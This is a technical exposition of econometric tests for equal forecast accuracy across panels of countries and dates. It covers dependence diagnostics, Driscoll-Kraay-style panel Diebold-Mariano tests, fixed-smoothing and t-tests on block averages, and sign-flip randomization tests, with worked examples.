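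A factor can be strong without affecting every unit. If it always affects a fifth of them, its effect on the average over that fifth does not disappear as the number of units grows. Qu and colleagues simulated panels in which each group of units had its own factor, independent of the factors in other groups. With five groups, the test that assumes independence typically rejected a true null more than 40% of the time for 50 units and more than 70% for 100, and a long record again did not help.

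As a panel grows, some shocks reach more units but a smaller share of them. Chudik and Pesaran describe these cases with an exponent $\alpha$ that Bailey, Kapetanios and Pesaran introduced. If a factor reaches about $n^\alpha$ of the $n$ units, the average correlation between units is of the order of $n^{2\alpha-2}$. *Interactive, Grouped and Non-separable Fixed Effects* (2025), a guide for practitioners, calls a factor strong if $\alpha = 1$, semi-strong if $\alpha$ is between 1/2 and 1, semi-weak if it is between 0 and 1/2, and weak if it is 0.

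By the definition above, dependence is weak for any $\alpha$ below 1, but it can still distort the test. The factor $1+(n-1)r$ grows like $n^{2\alpha-1}$, so with a semi-strong factor, the error from assuming independence grows with the panel. Suppose a shock reaches 32 of 100 units, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.75$, and the correlation between affected units is 0.6. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.06, and the false rejection rate is 46%. With 10,000 units and the same exponent, the shock reaches 1,000 units. The average correlation falls to 0.006, but the false rejection rate rises to 80%. The pooled mean is much more precise in the larger panel, but its reported standard error shrinks by more than its true standard error.

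### Detecting dependence in the loss differentials

An analyst with real forecasts has to estimate these correlations. The analyst subtracts each unit's mean from its loss differentials, as before, and then calculates the sample correlation $\hat\rho_{ij}$ between the demeaned differentials of every pair of units.

The oldest of the usual tests is that of Breusch and Pagan (1980), which adds up the squared correlations:

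$$LM = T\sum_{i<j}\hat\rho_{ij}^{\,2}.$$

If all pairs are uncorrelated and $T$ is large, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $n(n-1)/2$ degrees of freedom, one for each pair, or 406 for 29 countries. Because the correlations are squared, positive and negative ones cannot offset each other.

The Breusch-Pagan test is unreliable when there are many units and few dates. In theory, each term $T\hat\rho_{ij}^{\,2}$ has an expected value of 1 under independence, but for normally distributed series with 20 dates the expected value is 20/19. This error is tiny for one pair, but it adds up over the 4,950 pairs that 100 units form. The usual rescaling for large panels should give the statistic mean 0 and variance 1, but here the mean is about 2.6, so the test would usually reject independence even when the units are independent.

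Pesaran, Ullah and Yamagata (2008) corrected the mean and variance of the statistic for short samples, and Akgun and colleagues recommend this modified version for large panels. The correction assumes normally distributed errors, but differences between squared errors usually have heavier tails, so it is only approximate when there are few dates.

Pesaran (2004), in *General Diagnostic Tests for Cross Section Dependence in Panels*, proposed a test that uses the correlations without squaring them. Let $\bar{\hat\rho}$ be their average over all pairs. The CD statistic, short for cross-section dependence, is

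$$CD = \sqrt{\frac{T\,n(n-1)}{2}}\;\bar{\hat\rho},$$

and it approximately follows a standard normal distribution under independence. Its mean is exactly zero even in short panels, provided the errors have a symmetric distribution. If some units have missing dates, one can calculate each correlation from the dates that the two units share and multiply it by the square root of their number, as Chudik and Pesaran explain.

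The CD test suits a pooled comparison because, with equal variances, the average correlation is the $r$ in the variance formula. With 100 units and 20 dates, CD exceeds 1.96 once the average correlation exceeds 0.006. At that correlation, a test that assumes independence would falsely reject about 12% of the time. With only 10 dates, the false rejection rate at the point where CD reaches 1.96 is 15%. An insignificant CD statistic in a short panel is therefore weak evidence that the units are independent.

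A significant CD test result usually indicates more than a few isolated links. Pesaran (2012), in *Testing Weak Cross-Sectional Dependence in Large Panels*, shows that in large panels the test's null hypothesis is in effect sufficiently weak dependence, not complete independence. This null covers dependence exponents below 1/4 if $n$ and $T$ grow at the same rate, and up to nearly 1/2 if $T$ hardly grows. The Breusch-Pagan tests are more sensitive to a few correlated pairs, which matter little for the average over a large panel.

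The main weakness of the CD test is that positive and negative correlations cancel. This happens when forecast 1 is too optimistic for half the countries and too pessimistic for the rest. It also happens if the analyst has subtracted each date's average from the data. The remaining values then sum to zero at every date, so if the variances are equal, the average correlation is exactly $-1/(n-1)$. With 100 units and 20 dates, CD is then −3.2, however strongly the original differentials were correlated. *The Incidental Parameters Problem in Testing for Remaining Cross-section Correlation* (2018) shows that the standard distribution of CD fails more generally once a model includes period-specific parameters.

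The same difficulty arises when an analyst estimates the common factors, removes them and tests what is left. *How to Detect Network Dependence in Latent Factor Models?* (2021) shows that the standard CD test is valid if all the factors are weak but not if any is strong, and derives a corrected version for that case. A simpler first check on a set of forecasts is to apply both the modified Breusch-Pagan test and the CD test to the original loss differentials.

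None of these tests says whether the dependence comes from common factors or from links between neighbours. For this, Akgun and colleagues use a criterion by Bai and Ng (2002). It fits the differentials with $m = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ factors and records the average squared residual $V(m)$. The chosen number of factors minimises

$$IC_{p1}(m) = \ln V(m) + m\,c\,\ln(1/c), \qquad c = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{T}.$$

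(Akgun and colleagues print the formula without the first logarithm, which would make the answer depend on the units of the loss.) Every extra factor improves the fit, so the second term penalizes each one. With 29 countries and 19 years, the penalty is 0.21 per factor, so another factor has to reduce the remaining variance by about 19% to be worth including. Zero factors suggests weak dependence, and one or more suggests strong dependence.

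In the OECD and IMF growth forecasts for those 29 countries, the Breusch-Pagan tests rejected independence and the criterion chose six factors. That number is unreliable, because in simulations by Akgun and colleagues the criterion almost always chose too many factors in small samples. Even in the spatial design, which had no factors, it performed acceptably only when the panel had more than about 50 units or dates.

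The estimated factors are better evidence of a common shock. The first three fell sharply in 2009, during the financial crisis. The first factor had negative loadings for 20 of the 29 countries and positive loadings for the others, so part of its effect cancels in the overall average.

Akgun and colleagues suggest using these diagnostics to choose a test of equal accuracy, but they acknowledge that choosing the test this way may change the false rejection rate. An analyst can avoid the choice by using a test that is valid under both weak and strong dependence.

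## Tests of equal accuracy over the whole panel

Every test of the overall null divides the mean loss differential $\bar d$, taken over all units and dates, by an estimate of its standard error. The tests differ in which covariances between units that estimate includes. Akgun and colleagues developed a family of such tests, ranging from one that ignores all these covariances to one that includes them all. The latter is valid under both weak and strong dependence. It is also easy to compute, because it is the Diebold-Mariano test applied to the loss differential averaged across units at each date.

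### Which covariances to count

Let $\tilde d_{it}$ be the loss differential of unit $i$ at date $t$ minus that unit's mean over time. In most of these tests, the estimated variance of $\bar d$ has the form

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{(nT)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} k(|t-s|)\,\tilde d_{it}\,\tilde d_{js}.$$

The weight $k(|t-s|)$ is 1 when the two dates are the same and falls to zero as the gap between them grows, since distant dates should be almost unrelated. A common choice is the Bartlett kernel, which equals $1-|t-s|/J$ for gaps shorter than $J$ and zero for longer ones. The weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much the covariance between units $i$ and $j$ counts. The test statistic is $\bar d$ divided by the square root of this variance, and its threshold is the usual normal value of 1.96.

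S1, the test that assumes independent units, sets $w_{ij}$ to zero for every pair of different units. It allows for correlation over time within each unit, but it rejects far too often when the same shocks affect many units.

The next test, S2, is for weak dependence. It uses a second kernel, based on the distance $\delta_{ij}$ between two units:

$$w_{ij} = k_S\!\left(\frac{\delta_{ij}}{\delta^*}\right).$$

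With a Bartlett kernel, the weight falls linearly from 1 at distance zero to 0 at the cut-off $\delta^*$. The distance can be geographic or economic, such as how little two countries trade. The test requires the correlation between units to fade with distance and the cut-off to grow with the panel. The analyst also needs to know the distances, and economic theory often gives little help in choosing between several plausible measures.

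If no distances are available, S2 has a version that estimates the variance from only $m$ of the $n$ units. It keeps all the covariances among those $m$ units and assumes that they are typical of the panel:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n\,m\,T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} k(|t-s|)\,\tilde d_{it}\,\tilde d_{js}.$$

The result depends on which units the analyst picks. Akgun and colleagues suggest calculating the statistic for many different subsets and taking the smallest value, which avoids false rejections but may greatly reduce power.

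### Keeping every covariance

The third test, S3, sets $w_{ij}=1$ for every pair of units, near or far. The double sum over units then simplifies. Let $\bar d_t$ be the average loss differential over the $n$ units at date $t$. In a balanced panel,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde d_{it} = n(\bar d_t - \bar d),$$

and therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde d_{it}\,\tilde d_{js} = n^2(\bar d_t-\bar d)(\bar d_s-\bar d).$$

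The $n^2$ cancels, which leaves

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}k(|t-s|)(\bar d_t-\bar d)(\bar d_s-\bar d) = \frac{\hat\omega^2}{T},$$

where $\hat\omega^2$ is an ordinary estimate of the long-run variance of the series $\bar d_1,\dots,\bar d_T$. The test statistic is

$$S_3 = \sqrt{T}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega},$$

which is the Diebold-Mariano statistic for a single series. With the Bartlett kernel,

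$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{J}\right)\hat\gamma_j ,$$

and S3 is the panel Diebold-Mariano test of Qu and colleagues. They multiply each date average by $\sqrt n$ first, but this factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and so has no effect.

*Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimation With Spatially Dependent Panel Data* (Driscoll and Kraay, 1998) developed this variance estimator for panel data in general. An analyst can therefore get S3 from standard regression software by regressing the loss differentials on a constant with Driscoll-Kraay standard errors, although some programs add a small-sample correction. To test a weighted overall null, such as one with GDP weights, the analyst replaces $\bar d_t$ with the weighted average at each date.

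### A small panel

The following loss differentials are invented. There are four countries and eight years, and the mean of 0.3 favours forecast 2.

| Year | A | B | C | D | Date average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
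| 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

S3 needs only the last column. Subtracting 0.3 gives deviations of 0.6, 0.3, −0.5, −0.7, −0.2, 0, 0.5 and 0. Their squares add up to 1.48, so $\hat\gamma_0 = 1.48/8 = 0.185$. The products of neighbouring deviations add up to 0.52, so $\hat\gamma_1 = 0.52/8 = 0.065$. With $J=2$, the first autocovariance has a weight of one half and all later ones have a weight of zero:

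$$\hat\omega^2 = 0.185 + 2\times\tfrac12\times 0.065 = 0.25, \qquad S_3 = \sqrt 8\times\frac{0.3}{0.5} = 1.70 .$$

The other tests need the individual columns. For S2, suppose that A and B are neighbours, as are C and D, and that the spatial kernel gives each of these two pairs a weight of one half and the other pairs zero. All three tests use the same time kernel.

| Test | Covariances between countries | Standard error | Test statistic |
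|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | None | 0.097 | 3.11 |
| S2 | Half of A–B and C–D | 0.112 | 2.67 |
| S3 | All | 0.177 | 1.70 |

S1 and S2 reject equal accuracy, but S3 does not. The four countries had good and bad years at the same time, even when they were not neighbours, and S2 does not account for most of this dependence. The partial-sample version of S2 is 2.18 with A and B and 2.65 with C and D.

### Why dependence between units is harmless but short records are not

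S3 does not require a model of how the units are related. If a recession affects the overall average, it moves that year's date average far from its mean and raises the estimated variance. If its effects on different countries cancel out, they also cancel in the date average. The test's conditions therefore apply only to the series of date averages. Qu and colleagues prove that the statistic is approximately normal in long panels if this series has slightly more than two finite moments and depends only weakly on its distant past. They place no restriction on the dependence between units, so shocks can even affect units nonlinearly, for example if a country reacts only to large recessions.

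The disadvantage is that the variance estimate uses only the $T$ date averages, however many units the panel contains. A panel of 150 countries over ten years has 1,500 loss differentials but only ten date averages.

Common shocks also limit how much extra units can improve the precision of $\bar d$, as the variance formula in the previous section showed. The standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nT}$ if the units are independent, but as $n$ grows it becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ if a common factor does not cancel out in the average. The analyst does not need to know which case applies, because the formula for S3 contains $\sqrt T$ in both and $\hat\omega$ shrinks as units are added if the dependence is weak.

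A short record can also mislead if it contains no example of a rare event. Suppose that the average loss differential is −0.1 in normal years, which favours forecast 1, and +1.9 in crisis years, which make up one year in 20 on average. The two forecasts are equally accurate in expectation, since $0.95\times(-0.1)+0.05\times 1.9=0$. A ten-year panel has a 60% chance of containing no crisis. In that case, all ten date averages will be close to −0.1 if the panel is large, and S3 will reject equal accuracy in favour of forecast 1. Even a 30-year panel has a 21% chance of containing no crisis.

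### Very few dates

For one-step forecasts whose loss differentials are uncorrelated over time, Akgun and colleagues give a version of S3 that works with a small, fixed number of dates. It is the ordinary one-sample t-test on the date averages:

$$\tilde S_3 = \frac{\sqrt T\,\bar d}{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\bar d_t-\bar d)^2 .$$

The critical values come from Student's t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold is 2.26 for ten dates, 2.78 for five, and 12.7 for two.

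In the small panel above, S3 without autocovariances is 1.97, which is just significant by the normal threshold. The t-test version is 1.85, well below the threshold of 2.36 for eight dates. This difference can explain the false rejections of S3 in short panels. If the date averages are normal and independent over time, S3 without autocovariances rejects a true null 9.6% of the time for ten dates. In the simulations of Akgun and colleagues, the rate was between 8% and 11%.

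The t distribution is exact only if the date averages are normally distributed. Averaging over many units makes them approximately normal when dependence is weak. When dependence is strong, the common factors do not average out, so they have to be close to normal themselves. Akgun and colleagues tested the robustness of $\tilde S_3$ by giving half the units heavy-tailed errors, and its false rejection rate stayed between about 4% and 6%. However, they kept the common factors normal, so this experiment does not cover common shocks that are mostly small but occasionally huge, like financial crises.

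### Estimating the common factors

Another approach is to estimate the common factors and build the variance from them. Principal components analysis finds the factors $\hat f_t$ and loadings $\hat\lambda_i$ that leave the smallest average squared residual $\hat\varepsilon_{it}$. Let $\hat c_t$ be the average over units of the estimated common part, $\hat\lambda_i'\hat f_t$. The variance estimate is

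$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t,s}k(|t-s|)\,\hat c_t\,\hat c_s + \frac{1}{(nT)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t,s}k(|t-s|)\,\hat\varepsilon_{it}\,\hat\varepsilon_{is}.$$

The first term covers the common shocks. The second is calculated as if the residuals of different units were independent. This assumption matters little in a large panel with strong factors, because the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. If the analyst includes no factors, the first term disappears and the test becomes S1.

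This version requires a linear factor model for the loss differentials. Qu and colleagues object that it is unclear whether such a model should describe the forecast errors or the loss differentials, and that the choice may affect the conclusion. S3 does not require this choice.

In simulations of the overall null by Akgun and colleagues, the factor-based test detected real differences about as often as S3, so power is not a reason to prefer it here. With ten units and ten dates, S3 detected a real difference 74.5% of the time, and the factor-based test did so 73.8% of the time when it used the correct number of factors. The two tests were similarly close in larger panels. These results do not support Akgun and colleagues' claim that the factor-based test has more power than S3 when the factor model is correct.

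### Size and power in simulations

Akgun and colleagues ran the tests on the spatial and factor designs from the previous section. In the spatial design, each error is half the average error of the neighbouring units plus a new shock, rescaled to a fixed average variance. The two forecasts have independent errors, and the loss is the squared error. Neither design has correlation over time, so the tests use no autocovariances.

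The table gives false rejection rates at a nominal 5% level for panels of 100 units. (The figures for $\tilde S_3$ come from the variant with heavy-tailed errors.)

| Test | Spatial, 10 dates | Spatial, 100 dates | Factors, 10 dates | Factors, 100 dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2, correct distances | 8.4% | 6.3% | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| S2, partial sample | 13.4% | 7.7% | 54.0% | 52.3% |
| S3 | 10.0% | 5.4% | 8.5% | 4.7% |
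| Factor-based, estimated number of factors | 11.2% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| $\tilde S_3$ | 4.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

S2 works reasonably well for the weak dependence it was designed for. Even when distances were wrongly calculated as if the units lay along a line instead of on a grid, it rejected a true null only 8.3% of the time with 100 units and 100 dates. With common factors, it rejects a true null more than half the time, and adding dates does not reduce that rate. The spatial kernel gives no weight to pairs of distant units, but a common factor makes distant units as correlated as neighbours.

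The partial-sample version instead fails because it estimates the variance from only 11 of the 100 units. An average correlation of 0.59 between units multiplies the variance of a mean by 6.9 for 11 units but by 59 for 100. The test uses the smaller factor, so its standard error is too small by a factor of 2.9. This implies a false rejection rate of about 50%, close to the simulated 52.3%.

The factor-based test has the opposite weakness. In large spatial panels, the criterion for the number of factors correctly gives zero, but the test then reduces to S1, which does not account for the remaining correlation between neighbours. In the factor design, using one factor instead of two made almost no difference. Both factors have loadings that average 1, so they affect the date average mostly through their sum, which a single estimated factor can capture.

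To measure power, Akgun and colleagues made one forecast worse than the other. In the spatial design, they raised one forecast's mean squared error by 20%. In the factor design, they gave every unit a mean differential of about 0.65 standard deviations. These are the rejection rates of S3:

| Panel | Spatial design | Factor design |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units, 10 dates | 16.5% | 74.5% |
| 100 units, 10 dates | 68.5% | 79.0% |
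| 10 units, 20 dates | 21.7% | 93.1% |
| 10 units, 100 dates | 63.5% | 100% |

Power can be compared only within a column, because the two columns use accuracy differences of different sizes. In the spatial design, 90 more units raised power about as much as 90 more dates. In the factor design, 90 more units raised power by less than five percentage points, whereas ten more dates raised it by almost 19. An analyst who can add either countries or dates should therefore add dates if common shocks are important.

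Using S3 when S2 would have been valid reduces power somewhat. With ten units and 100 dates in the spatial design, S2 detected the difference 70.8% of the time and S3 63.5%. Part of this gap arises because S2 also rejected a true null more often, in 8.7% of samples compared with 5.9% for S3.

### Persistent loss differentials

Qu and colleagues added correlation over time. In their first design, the units are independent, and each forecast error equals 0.5 or 0.8 times the previous one plus a new shock. Their second design is the one with a separate factor for each group, and one version adds a global factor. The factors and unit-specific errors all have an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5. (They also repeated both designs of Akgun and colleagues, in which S3 again had roughly the right size.) They simulated 1,000 panels for each combination of 50 or 100 units and 50 to 1,000 dates, with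 squared loss and a Bartlett kernel with $J = T^{1/3}$.

| Design | S3, 50 dates | S3, 1,000 dates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent units, coefficient 0.5 | 10–12% | 6–7% |
| Independent units, coefficient 0.8 | 25–28% | 13–14% |
| Group factors | 10–12% | 6–7% |
| Group and global factors | 10% | 7–8% |

Adding factors hardly affects S3, but greater persistence does. With a coefficient of 0.8, loss differentials at consecutive dates have a correlation of $0.8^2=0.64$, and the long-run variance is 4.6 times the ordinary variance. With 50 dates, the Bartlett kernel covers gaps of only two or three dates and would capture about half of the long-run variance even with the exact autocovariances. With 1,000 dates, it would capture about four fifths. Doubling the number of units does not help, because the date averages are just as persistent in a larger panel.

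A coefficient of 0.8 is high for forecast errors, and Qu and colleagues expect real errors to be much less persistent. High persistence is mainly a concern for multi-step forecasts and comparisons with a naive benchmark, for the reasons given in the first section.

### Fixed-smoothing tests

Using the normal threshold of 1.96 means treating $\hat\omega$ as if it were the true value. In a short panel $\hat\omega$ is noisy, and a test statistic can be large only because $\hat\omega$ happens to be small. Fixed-smoothing methods account for this noise when setting the threshold.

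Akgün and colleagues, in their paper on unknown groups, use a version for panels that measures how strongly the date averages follow $B$ slow cosine waves:

$$\hat\Lambda_j = \sqrt{\frac2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\bar d_t-\bar d)\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi j\,(t-\frac12)}{T}\right],\qquad \hat\omega_B^2 = \frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\hat\Lambda_j^2 .$$

The first wave completes half a cycle over the whole record, the second a full cycle, and so on. The slow waves are the relevant ones because slow movements in the series are what make its overall mean uncertain. In a long panel with weak dependence over time, each $\hat\Lambda_j$ is approximately normal with variance $\omega^2$, and they are independent of each other and of $\bar d$. The estimate $\hat\omega_B^2$ therefore behaves like an average of $B$ independent squared normal variables. Under the null,

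$$W = \frac{T\,\bar d^{\,2}}{\hat\omega_B^2}$$

follows an F distribution with 1 and $B$ degrees of freedom. Equivalently, $\sqrt T\,\bar d/\hat\omega_B$ follows a t distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom. The single-series test of Coroneo and Iacone works in the same way, but uses both a sine and a cosine wave at each frequency, which is why it has $2m$ degrees of freedom.

In the small panel, four waves give $\hat\omega_B^2 = 0.34$ and $W = 2.12$, below the 5% threshold of 7.71 (in t units, 1.46 against 2.78). Using all $T-1=7$ waves would reproduce $\tilde S_3$ exactly, because seven waves account for all the variation in eight date averages. The small-$T$ test is therefore the special case in which all seven waves get equal weight, which is appropriate if there is no correlation over time.

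If there is correlation over time, setting $B$, the number of waves, too high makes $\hat\omega_B$ too small, because fast waves are weaker than slow ones in a persistent series. Setting it too low makes $\hat\omega_B$ noisy, which raises the threshold and reduces power. The threshold for the t statistic is 2.57 with five waves and 2.14 with 14. For the design with a coefficient of 0.8 and 50 dates, a rough calculation gives a false rejection rate of about 7% with five waves and 14% with 14, compared with the 25–28% that Qu and colleagues found for S3. Akgün and colleagues make $B$ proportional to $T^{2/3}$ and choose the multiple according to how persistent the series is.

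Evidence from single series also supports these methods. *ForeComp* (2026), which presents an R package for Diebold-Mariano tests, reports simulations in which tests with normal critical values rejected much too often in short samples. Fixed-smoothing tests had better size and competitive size-adjusted power. A related approach keeps a kernel estimate, such as the Bartlett estimate, but changes the critical values. According to *Robust Inference in Short Linear Panels with Fixed Effects with Endogenous Covariates*, Vogelsang (2012) worked out the theory of this approach for panel regressions with Driscoll-Kraay standard errors.

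### Choosing a test

Akgun and colleagues recommend a three-step procedure:

1. Test whether the loss differentials are correlated between units and, if they are, estimate the number of common factors, using the methods in the previous section.
2. Test for correlation over time by regressing each loss differential on its own past values, with a separate intercept for each unit. If the first step found dependence between units, cluster the standard errors by date. If past values have no significant effect, leave the autocovariances out of the variance estimate.
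3. Choose the test of equal accuracy. Use S1 if the units appear independent, S2 or S3 if they are dependent but the criterion finds no common factors, and S3 or the factor-based test if it finds at least one.

The second step requires a choice of how many past values to include. The analyst starts with a generous number and removes the longest lag until the longest remaining one is significant. The significance level for this search becomes stricter in larger panels:

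$$\alpha_{nT} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\ln(0.25)\,\sqrt{nT}}{10}\right).$$

This is 25% for a panel with 100 observations and about 4% for 29 countries over 19 years. Regressions of this kind tend to underestimate positive autocorrelation when there are few dates, because subtracting each unit's mean creates a slight negative correlation between its values. An insignificant result from a short panel is therefore not a strong reason to ignore the autocovariances.

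Choosing a test in this way can change its false rejection rate because all three steps use the same data. An analyst whose sample happens to show unusually low correlation between units will choose S1, even if the true correlation is high enough to make S1 unreliable. The final threshold of 1.96 does not allow for this. Akgun and colleagues did not study how much the false rejection rate changes as a result.

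$S_3$ is valid in all three cases, so the simplest solution is to choose it before looking at the data. This loses a little power if the units turn out to be independent or only weakly dependent. For one-step forecasts with no reason to expect correlation over time, the t-test version $\tilde S_3$ is better in short panels. If correlation over time is likely, the fixed-smoothing version is safer.

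The R package pEPA, described in *Tests of Equal Predictive Accuracy for Panels of Forecasts* (Drachal, 2024), includes S1, S3 and the panel Diebold-Mariano test. For the panel Diebold-Mariano test, $J$ defaults to the rounded cube root of $T$. The package offers squared, absolute and scaled losses, and an asymmetric loss for cases where forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high. It has no function for S2, the factor-based test or fixed smoothing. To run a fixed-smoothing test of the overall null, an analyst can average the loss differentials at each date and apply any single-series method to the result, including those in *ForeComp*.

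## Tests for groups and periods chosen in advance

A test of the overall null cannot detect differences in accuracy that cancel out across groups. An analyst who suspects such differences, and who chose the groups before looking at the results, can test the group null instead. Separate 5% tests for each group would reject a true group null too often. With five independent groups, at least one test would reject 23% of the time.

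Akgun and colleagues propose a joint test that measures how far the set of group means lies from zero, which requires estimating every covariance between groups. Qu and colleagues propose a joint test that treats each group's mean as a single observation and runs a t-test on these few observations. The same t-test works for blocks of time. Each team has a serious objection to the other's test, and both objections are largely correct.

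### A Wald test on the group means

Let $\bar d_{gt}$ be the average loss differential of the units in group $g$ at date $t$, and let the vector $\bar{\mathbf d}=(\bar d_1,\dots,\bar d_G)'$ hold the means of these $G$ series over time. The test statistic is

$$C = T\,\bar{\mathbf d}'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\,\bar{\mathbf d},$$

where $\hat\Omega$ is an estimate of the long-run covariance matrix of the $G$ series. If the group null is true, $C$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $G$ degrees of freedom in long panels. The 5% threshold is 5.99 for two groups and 11.07 for five. The theory assumes that each group keeps a fixed share of the units as the panel grows.

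The versions of this test match those for the overall null. C1 assumes independent units, C2 allows for weak dependence, and C3 keeps every covariance. Another version estimates common factors. With a single group, C3 is the square of S3.

The small panel from the previous section shows why the covariances between groups matter. If countries A and B form one group and C and D another, the group means are 0.35 and 0.25. Without autocovariances, their separate test statistics are 2.03 and 1.84. If the groups were independent, $C$ would be the sum of the squares of these statistics, 7.54, and the test would reject. But the two groups' results rose and fell together from year to year, with a correlation of 0.95. C3 accounts for this correlation and equals 4.25, which is not significant.

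Akgun and colleagues tested these statistics in their spatial and factor designs, which have no correlation over time. The table gives false rejection rates at a nominal 5% level for 100 units in two groups.

| Test | Spatial, 10 dates | Spatial, 100 dates | Factors, 10 dates | Factors, 100 dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 12.9% | 10.2% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| C2, correct distances | 8.6% | 6.1% | 52.7% | 49.9% |
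| C2, partial sample | 19.4% | 5.5% | 56.8% | 49.3% |
| C3 | 15.7% | 5.7% | 14.9% | 5.2% |
| Factor-based, two factors | 13.9% | 8.8% | 13.3% | 5.4% |

C3 is the only one of these tests whose false rejection rate comes close to 5% in both designs, and only with a long record. Like the normal threshold for S3, its chi-squared threshold does not account for the noise in $\hat\Omega$. If the date averages are normally distributed and uncorrelated over time, one can calculate the resulting false rejection rate exactly. With two groups, it is 15.3% for ten dates and 5.8% for 100, close to the simulated rates.

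### A t-test on a handful of averages

The t-test of Qu and colleagues does not need $\hat\Omega$. Suppose there are $K$ averages $x_1,\dots,x_K$, one for each group or time block. The statistic is the ordinary one-sample t-statistic,

$$t=\frac{\sqrt K\,\bar x}{s},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(x_j-\bar x)^2 ,$$

and the critical values come from Student's t distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. For time blocks, $x_j$ is the average loss differential over all units and all dates in the block. For groups of units, Qu and colleagues multiply each group's mean by the square root of its number of units, which gives large and small groups similar variances if the units are independent.

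The textbook t-test assumes that all observations have the same variance, which is unlikely for groups of different countries or for calm and turbulent periods. Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t-Statistic Based Correlation and Heterogeneity Robust Inference*, used a result by Bakirov and Székely to show that this rarely matters. If the observations are independent and normal, the t-test rejects a true null no more often than it should at a significance level of 5% or lower, even when the variances differ. In the extreme case where one average is far larger in absolute value than all the others, $t$ is close to 1 or −1, well short of any usual threshold, so the test does not reject.

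The guarantee depends on the significance level and the number of averages:

- up to 8.3%, it holds for any number of averages from two upwards;
- up to 10%, it holds for at most 14 averages;
- up to 20%, it holds for two or three averages.

For other combinations, *New Approaches to Robust Inference on Market (Non-)Efficiency* (2020) points out that one can calculate valid p-values from the same theory.

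For example, five time blocks with averages of 0.4, 0.1, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.241, so $t=\sqrt5\times0.24/0.241=2.23$. The 5% threshold with four degrees of freedom is 2.78, so the test does not reject equal accuracy. At the 10% level, which is allowed for five blocks, the threshold is 2.13 and the test rejects.

The averages also have to be approximately normal and independent of each other. The average for a group of units can be approximately normal if the record is long. The average for a time block can be approximately normal if there are many weakly dependent units or many dates per block. With one-date blocks, the test is identical to $\tilde S_3$ from the previous section, and any common shocks again have to be close to normal.

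As with S3, dependence between units at the same date does not invalidate the time-block test. Dependence between neighbouring blocks is a problem, but it weakens as the blocks get longer. An analyst can also reduce it by leaving out a few dates between blocks. For optimal forecasts $h$ steps ahead, a gap of $h-1$ dates removes the overlap between the forecast errors of neighbouring blocks.

Using more blocks lowers the threshold but makes each block shorter, which leaves neighbouring blocks more correlated. If a test with a known standard error would detect a real difference 80% of the time, a t-test would detect it about 56% of the time with five blocks and about 70% with ten. But when Qu and colleagues simulated forecast errors with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8 over 50 dates, the test falsely rejected 6–7% of the time with five blocks and 11–12% with ten. In that design, the correlation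 between neighbouring blocks is about 0.13 for blocks of ten dates and about 0.28 for blocks of five.

### Flipping the signs

A randomization test uses the same averages but does not need the t distribution. If the null is true and each average is symmetrically distributed around zero, an average of 0.4 was as likely as −0.4. If the averages are also independent, every combination of plus and minus signs was equally likely. The analyst therefore computes the sum for each of the $2^K$ combinations and checks whether the observed sum is unusually large among these sums.

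Randomization tests control the false rejection rate exactly, even in small samples, if the data have the required symmetry (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024, *Randomization Inference*). *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption* (Canay, Romano and Shaikh, 2017) extends the theory to data that are only approximately symmetric, such as averages over a fixed number of large groups, even if those averages have different variances.

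Qu and colleagues define the p-value as the share of sign combinations whose sum is strictly larger in absolute value than the observed one:

$$\hat p = 2^{-K}\,\#\left\{(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_K)\in\{-1,1\}^K:\ \left|\sum_j \xi_j x_j\right|>\left|\sum_j x_j\right|\right\}.$$

In the example, the observed sum is 1.2. The only larger absolute sum is 1.4, which occurs when all five signs are positive or all are negative. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 6.25%.

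The strict inequality matters when there are few blocks. Four of the 32 combinations give exactly 1.2 in absolute value, and counting them would raise the p-value to 6/32, or 18.75%. Two of these ties are unavoidable because the observed combination and its mirror image always have the same absolute sum. The other two occur because the averages 0.1 and −0.1 have the same size, which rarely happens with unrounded data.

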